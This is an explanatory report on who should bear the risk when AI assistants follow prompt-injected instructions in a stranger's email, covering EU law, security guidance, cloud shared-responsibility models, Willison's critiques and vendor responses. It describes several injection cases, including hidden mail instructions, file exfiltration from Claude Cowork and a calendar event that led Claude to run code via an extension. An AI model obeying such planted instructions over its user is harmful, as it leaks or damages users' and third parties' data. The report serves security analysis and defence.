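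In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar breach, in which hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not prove the safeguards were inadequate, but that the data controller has to prove they were appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage. A vendor or firm whose main evidence was a trusted-source warning would have a weak case.

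The teacher has no such duties, because the GDPR exempts purely personal use, but the vendor does, since it is usually the controller for its consumer service. She can claim for distress as well as lost money, but she must show that the vendor broke the rules and that she suffered some damage.

### Official guidance

Security agencies have published non-binding advice that resembles the engineers' rule. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners urged software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. They suggested replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides" for products that start out safe. Lockdown Mode takes the opposite approach, since customers have to turn it on.

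*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with US and other agencies in November 2023, says providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain because users often lack the visibility or expertise to understand the risks. The UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, from January 2025, says developers or operators should back human oversight with technical measures where it serves as a control.

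Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before use, choosing the points where a person must approve its actions, and checking over time whether that approval still works. The authority intended to keep revising the framework, so a company should look for the latest version. The same month, the UK's data protection regulator reported on agents and reminded organisations that they remain responsible for data protection when they use agents.

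An auditor can use these documents to question a vendor even though nobody can enforce them. A regulator or court might also consult them when deciding what counted as reasonable security.

### The teacher and the firm, rule by rule

| Rule | The teacher | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Apply, within the limits of consumer law | Apply, with the cap on what the vendor pays |
| Digital Content Directive | Applies | Does not apply, because the firm isn't a consumer |
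| ISO 12100 and ISO 14971 | Do not apply to assistants | Do not apply to assistants |
| US product liability, if they were in the US | Might apply, but copied mail is a poor fit | Probably does not apply to a purely financial loss |
| AI Act, Article 9(5) | Does not apply | Does not apply to ordinary mail; might apply to ranking job applicants, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Might apply to deleted mail, not to copied mail alone | Does not apply |
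| Cyber Resilience Act | Might apply to the vendor's app, mostly from December 2027 | Might apply to the vendor's app, mostly from December 2027 |
| GDPR | Applies to the vendor | Applies to the firm and the vendor |
| Official guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary |

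## Dividing the responsibility between vendor, administrator and user

The law only partly determines who carries the risk when an assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email. Much of the rest depends on which duties a vendor can fairly leave to its customers. Vendors and their critics both talk about "shared responsibility", but they disagree about which duties those are.

### The case for sharing

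The surveying firm knows things about its mail that no vendor can know, such as which inbox receives clients' bank details and which project has to stay secret until Friday. It also decides whether to connect a mailbox, and its employees save time if it does. If the firm thinks help with 190 draft replies a day is worth a small chance of a leak, a vendor has little basis for overruling it.

The vendor can't offer the firm a version without the risk either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that securing general-purpose agents "remains out of reach with current capabilities". If vendors had to wait for a complete fix, even people who understand the risk and have good reasons to accept it couldn't use connectors until then. A blind user who gets through an inbox in ten minutes instead of an hour may reasonably accept a risk that a bank would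 refuse.

This is also why OpenAI wants users to decide whether to use the features it labels as risky, "especially while working with their private data". Anthropic adds that holding agents back means giving up more as they learn to do work that once took a person or a team. It therefore favours releasing them if it can make the products safe. Both companies profit from this conclusion, but many of their customers would agree with it.

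*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that a user who agrees to the terms takes on responsibility for safe use, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs. Yet it also gives the agent, meaning the software that coordinates the model and the tools, "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm", and expects it to reject false results from its tools. In ChatGPT and Claude, the vendor makes both that software and the model, so even this argument leaves the vendor with a good deal of responsibility.

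### What the cloud model would assign to whom

Cloud providers and their customers already divide responsibility for security. Amazon Web Services' *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to Amazon and security "in" the cloud to the customer. Amazon looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. A customer who rents a virtual server has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. A customer who only stores files with Amazon has less to do, mainly classifying the files and setting who can open them.

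Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* applies the same idea to software as a service, a finished program that customers use over the internet. ChatGPT and Claude are this type of service. The provider manages the whole application, while the customer manages its own data, its organisation-wide settings and who may use the program.

Microsoft has also written a version for AI, in which a security duty generally goes to whoever performs the task. Whoever runs the model has to filter out harmful instructions, and whoever runs the application has to inspect what passes through plugins and data connectors. The customer is responsible for accounts, access, data and staff training. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft gives customers "full responsibility" for staff training. AWS likewise takes responsibility for the AI models behind its Security Agent, a testing tool.

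Microsoft makes the provider of a finished assistant responsible for both the connector and the AI model. The training company's hidden line reached the AI model through a data connector, so vendors who rely on the cloud model of shared responsibility accept more responsibility than the trusted-source warning suggests.

The customer's side of the analogy has a bigger problem. If the firm keeps client files on Amazon's storage service and an employee accidentally makes them public, the firm can see that the setting is wrong and change it back, which closes the hole completely. But if an employee connects Gmail through the official connector and hidden instructions in a stranger's email hijack the assistant, the firm has no setting that makes the model ignore those instructions.

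The analogy works much better for actions. Blocking the send tool or limiting email to approved domains is very like setting a firewall rule. The administrator can test the restriction, and it works whether or not the model recognises an attack. If the firm had such a setting and left it open without a reason, it would be fair to hold the firm partly responsible. The teacher in Ireland has fewer settings and no administrator. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) notes that cloud customers with more control take on more responsibility, and by that reasoning she should carry less than the firm.

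Cloud customers also get evidence about the provider's part. Outside auditors regularly test AWS's security, and AWS invites customers to use its compliance documents when they evaluate their own controls. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives examples of the evidence customers should require from AI vendors. For an ordinary email connector, the most useful evidence would be the missing attack success rate.

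### The case against passing the risk on

Critics argue that responsibility does not always match control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that software providers have, in some settings, shifted risk management to end users, which can undermine it when they lack practical control. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) finds that developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users "who cannot fully assess the risks". It recommends that researchers supply ready-made protections, such as sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, because the attacks are now beyond the expertise of typical developers as well as users.

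The vendor also chooses the model, the default settings and the release date, all before any customer sees the warning. Willison (2025) quotes an article in The Economist that accuses the industry of "rolling out powerful new tools with the lethal trifecta built in from the start". On this view, the argument that nobody can yet remove the risk is weaker than it looks, because the vendor chose to sell a product that has it.

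*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* also supports this criticism. It argues that careful design can secure agents built for one application, and demonstrates its six patterns in ten case studies. For example, a vendor could build a tool that only answers "what needs a reply today?" The model would read the mail but could return only message numbers in order of urgency, and ordinary software would display the subject lines. The newsletter's hidden line could still move the newsletter up the list, but no instruction could make this tool send mail or open a web address. Many customers would probably prefer a general product like Claude or ChatGPT to this narrower one, but vendors could offer both.

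Another weakness in OpenAI's argument about private data is that a mailbox mostly contains other people's words. The surveying firm can accept a risk to its own accounts, but its 5,000 clients never saw a label or ticked a box. The teacher's mailbox may include a friend's description of an illness. An individual's right to take risks is a good argument for letting people connect their own notes, but it only partly justifies letting them connect a mailbox.

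### Willison's objection

Simon Willison made the best-known complaint about this division of responsibility on 9 September 2025, the day Anthropic announced that Claude could create and edit files. The feature let Claude run programs on a server with limited internet access. In its help article, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of prompt injection and advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used or accessed data unexpectedly.

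Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, wrote that this advice looked like "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", but added "I'm not sure what more they can do!" Critics usually quote the first remark, but the second matters as much because in it Willison concedes part of the defenders' case.

Willison's review suggests that Anthropic could have blocked internet access entirely. ChatGPT's equivalent feature had none at the time, and Willison noted that this limited the damage an attacker could do. Anthropic instead allowed a short list of addresses that included GitHub, several sites from which programs download software components, and Anthropic's own service. Willison guessed that GitHub alone opened many ways to get data out. The researcher who later extracted files from Claude Cowork did so through Anthropic's own service, which few users would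 have thought suspicious even if they had been watching closely.

Six weeks after that review, OpenAI released its Atlas browser. The company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" and pointed to controls that users could apply themselves. In logged-out mode, the agent works without access to the user's accounts. In Watch Mode, it pauses on sensitive sites if the user switches to another tab.

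Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called logged-out mode "very smart" but thought that leaving security decisions to logged-in users was "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He tried Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site, and neither seemed to trigger it. This was one person's quick test just after the launch, so it is weak evidence of how Watch Mode works now.

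Stuckey compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn to use computers responsibly. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones did better because they tightly restrict what software can do. The history of Office macros fits Willison's account.

### What vendors have changed since

Defenders can answer that vendors have done a good deal since 2025. Lockdown Mode blocks several ways for data to leave, even if nobody recognises an attack. Claude asks before sending mail, at least outside Auto mode. OpenAI labels some features as carrying a risk, although it gives no figure.

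Willison objected to expecting users to spot a theft while it is happening. Lockdown Mode is the best of these answers to that objection, because the user makes one decision in advance and then has nothing to monitor. But people first have to learn that Lockdown Mode exists and decide they need it. OpenAI introduced it as unnecessary for most users, so the teacher would reasonably leave it off.

Approval prompts are a weaker answer to him, because people in Yan's study approved so many unrequested actions. Anthropic seems to share some of this doubt. Its post on containment compares how much each of its products relies on the user. Claude Code needs a user who can interpret typed commands. Anthropic lists no such reliance for Cowork, which runs code inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software.

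Anthropic writes that the virtual machine limits what a compromised Claude could damage "until the user adds connectors". It also moved connector programs that run on the user's own computer outside the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit inside it, tended to break, and sometimes needed to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other installed software and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. The engineering reasons were sensible, but the move returned part of the risk to the customer just when Anthropic had removed it elsewhere.

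### Reported flaws

Vendors show most clearly how they divide responsibility when someone reports a flaw, because they then have to decide whether they are responsible for fixing it.

Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak, in which files left through Anthropic's own service. It had to add the new key check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish genuine Cowork requests from those that used the attacker's key. No customer could have made this fix, so Anthropic was the right party to make it.

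Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer opened a downloaded project to review it, and the project's settings started a program before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the user had no chance to refuse. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before reading those settings.

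Anthropic declined to fix a flaw that LayerX, a browser security company, published on 9 February 2026. The flaw, described in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, involves extensions, which are connector programs that people install on their own computers through Anthropic's marketplace. LayerX put instructions in a calendar event, without hiding them, then asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to an extension that can run commands, and the computer ran the researchers' code. LayerX reports that the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users, and rated it 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

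According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It argued that users choose which programs to run and what permissions to give them. In this case, the user must have installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommended that users be as careful with these tools as with any other third-party software. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the security boundary "is defined by the user's configuration choices".

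Anthropic has a point. Geordie AI, another vendor, confirms that Claude's desktop app can't execute code when first installed, and that the user has to enable both the calendar connection and the tool that runs commands. Someone who installs a program for running commands, and then tells Claude not to ask before using it, has knowingly taken a large risk. LayerX wrote that no confirmation prompt appeared but didn't describe its permission settings, so its report doesn't show what a more cautious user would have experienced.

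The argument about caution is weaker because neither the calendar connector nor the command tool was malicious, so a careful user could have examined and approved both. The danger came from combining them, which Claude chose to do. LayerX argued that calendar text should never reach such a tool unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, which undercut any claim that this is just how agents work. LayerX's researcher also said that assistants from Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. But LayerX sells security products, and CSO Online didn't report an independent test of the comparison.

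Others in the article sided with Anthropic, at least partly. Roy Ben Alta, who heads an AI company and used to work at Meta, said nobody can "fix" agents' ability to chain actions together, because that is their purpose. He wanted companies to control which extensions employees install.

In 2026 Anthropic also declined to patch a flaw that OX Security found in the official MCP software kits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, OX estimated that the flaw affected up to 200,000 servers, and Anthropic told the researchers the behaviour was "expected".

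In the cases Anthropic fixed, a boundary it had built, such as the network filter or the trust question, had failed. In the LayerX case, it had built no boundary between the calendar and the command tool, so by its own definition nothing had failed. This rule is consistent, and a vendor needs some limit on what counts as its bug, but it also lets a vendor have fewer flaws by promising fewer boundaries. Security Boulevard's article makes a similar complaint, that AI vendors frequently classify attacks as "social engineering" or user misuse.

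The limit can also change. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an interview from about late 2023, Willison said Google had closed a route by which its chatbot could leak conversations through image addresses. ChatGPT could load images from outside servers in the same way, and he said OpenAI had repeatedly replied that it did not consider this an issue. By February 2026, OpenAI was listing protection against data theft through web addresses among its existing safeguards. An administrator can reasonably ask a vendor for a list of the security reports it has declined because the behaviour depends on the customer's configuration. That list would describe the customer's share of the responsibility more exactly than the help pages do.

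### Assigning each duty

Both arguments are easier to judge one duty at a time. For each duty, an auditor can ask who can see the risk, who can reduce it at the lowest cost, and who benefits from taking it.

| Duty | Who can see the risk | Who can reduce it most cheaply | Who benefits | Who should carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection defence | Vendor, from tests and from attacks on all its customers | Vendor | Both | Vendor |
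| Defaults | Vendor, which can measure how people use them | Vendor, with one change for everybody | Vendor from easier adoption, users from fewer prompts | Vendor. Administrators answer for loosening them |
| Outward channels | Vendor for technical routes, administrator for the firm's usual contacts | Vendor builds the limits, administrator fills them in | Both | Shared in a firm, vendor for personal users |
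| Choice of accounts | Administrator or user | Administrator or user, by not connecting an account | Mostly the customer | Administrator or user |
| Data sensitivity | Administrator or user | Administrator or user, by labelling or separating data | Mostly the customer | Administrator or user |
| Monitoring | Vendor across customers, administrator within the firm | Vendor for attack patterns, administrator for unusual activity | Both | Vendor and administrator |
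| Compensation | Vendor, if it measures success rates | Vendor, by spreading losses over its customers | Vendor from every subscription, customer from the time saved | Mostly vendor, less if the customer loosened a safe setting |

Defence against prompt injection is the clearest case of a vendor responsibility, because the vendor can train the model once for all its customers, who can't train it themselves.

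The customer is clearly responsible for choosing which accounts to connect and judging how sensitive their data is. Only the firm knows that a shared inbox is about to receive a confidential bid, and it can leave that inbox unconnected, losing nothing but some convenience. The teacher can quickly decide whether she wants an assistant reading letters from her doctor, but she needs the vendor to tell her plainly that anyone who writes to her may be able to influence the assistant.

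Defaults are harder, because a safe one also has drawbacks. In an invented example, 10,000 firms use an assistant that can send mail to anyone, and each administrator needs three hours to find, change and test the setting that prevents it. Together they would spend 30,000 hours, and firms whose administrators never look would stay exposed. If the vendor instead limited sending to people the user had already written to, and 4,000 firms each spent an hour loosening the limit, they would spend 4,000 hours. Even if every firm loosened it, the total would be 10,000. This leaves out the work firms would lose before they changed the setting, which could be large for a sales team, but it still shows why the vendor's choice matters more than any administrator's.

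An administrator who loosens a safe default should take responsibility for the change if the setting does what its name suggests and the vendor doesn't alter it later. This doesn't apply to team owners whose employees moved to Auto mode in October, because those owners didn't loosen any setting.

The vendor and the administrator both need to control the routes by which data can leave. Most administrators would never guess that an image or a search term can carry data out, so the vendor, which knows this, should close such routes or provide a switch for them. The firm writes to twelve councils and three insurers, and its administrator can put their domains on an approved list in a few minutes, if its plan has one.

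The vendor has an advantage in monitoring because it sees many customers at once. Stuckey described OpenAI's systems for quickly identifying and blocking attack campaigns, and Willison approved of them, though he noted that they come too late for the first victims. Administrators can look for activity that only someone at their firm would recognize as odd, such as a message from the accounts department to an unknown address.

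Administrators depend on the vendor for activity records. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explained that the isolation containing Claude also kept that software out. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Users can do very little of this, so the table assigns them none of it. They might notice and report a strange message in their sent folder, which would be useful, but nobody should count on it.

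Compensation departs furthest from current practice, because the vendor's terms mostly leave the loss with the customer. Suppose a vendor has a million subscribers, each with a mailbox connected, and one theft a year for every 100,000 mailboxes. If each of the ten victims lost $5,000, compensating them would cost $50,000, or five cents per subscriber. If thefts were a hundred times as common, it would cost $5 per subscriber a year, out of the $240 each one pays. The vendor could afford either amount far more easily than the teacher could afford to lose $5,000.

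Vendors could object that people who expect compensation take less care, but they could largely address this by paying less to anyone who had turned off approvals or allowed every action. A more serious objection is that one malicious email that works reliably could reach thousands of mailboxes in a night, so the losses might arrive all at once. The vendor would need reserves or insurance, and an insurer would want to know how often such attacks succeed, which would give vendors a financial reason to measure it.

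### Where the two sides agree

Nobody in this argument claims to have solved prompt injection. Willison calls 99% protection "a failing grade" in application security because attackers keep looking for the 1% that gets through. Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and needs other defences around it. Both would limit what the assistant can do rather than rely on it to recognise every attack.

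The people CSO Online interviewed also agreed more than the headline suggests. Ben Alta, who defended Anthropic's decision, thought it should improve its permission boundaries. Lambros, who criticised it, wanted every company to ask whether it had restricted how its agents combine tools before turning them on.

Both sides also want the division of responsibility written down. LayerX's researcher responded to Anthropic's refusal by calling for a shared responsibility model for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) says it wrote its framework because, after a failure, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls securing agents a shared responsibility of developers, deployers and users. The forum, whose members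 include all four vendors (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft), has therefore accepted a share in principle.

Critics and defenders still disagree about default settings and who should pay for a successful attack. A critic would start the teacher's assistant with its outward channels closed and have the vendor pay if an attack still succeeded. A defender would give her the full product with a clear explanation and let her close the channels herself. But both could accept that she is responsible for connecting the mailbox and the vendor for how its model treats a stranger's instructions.
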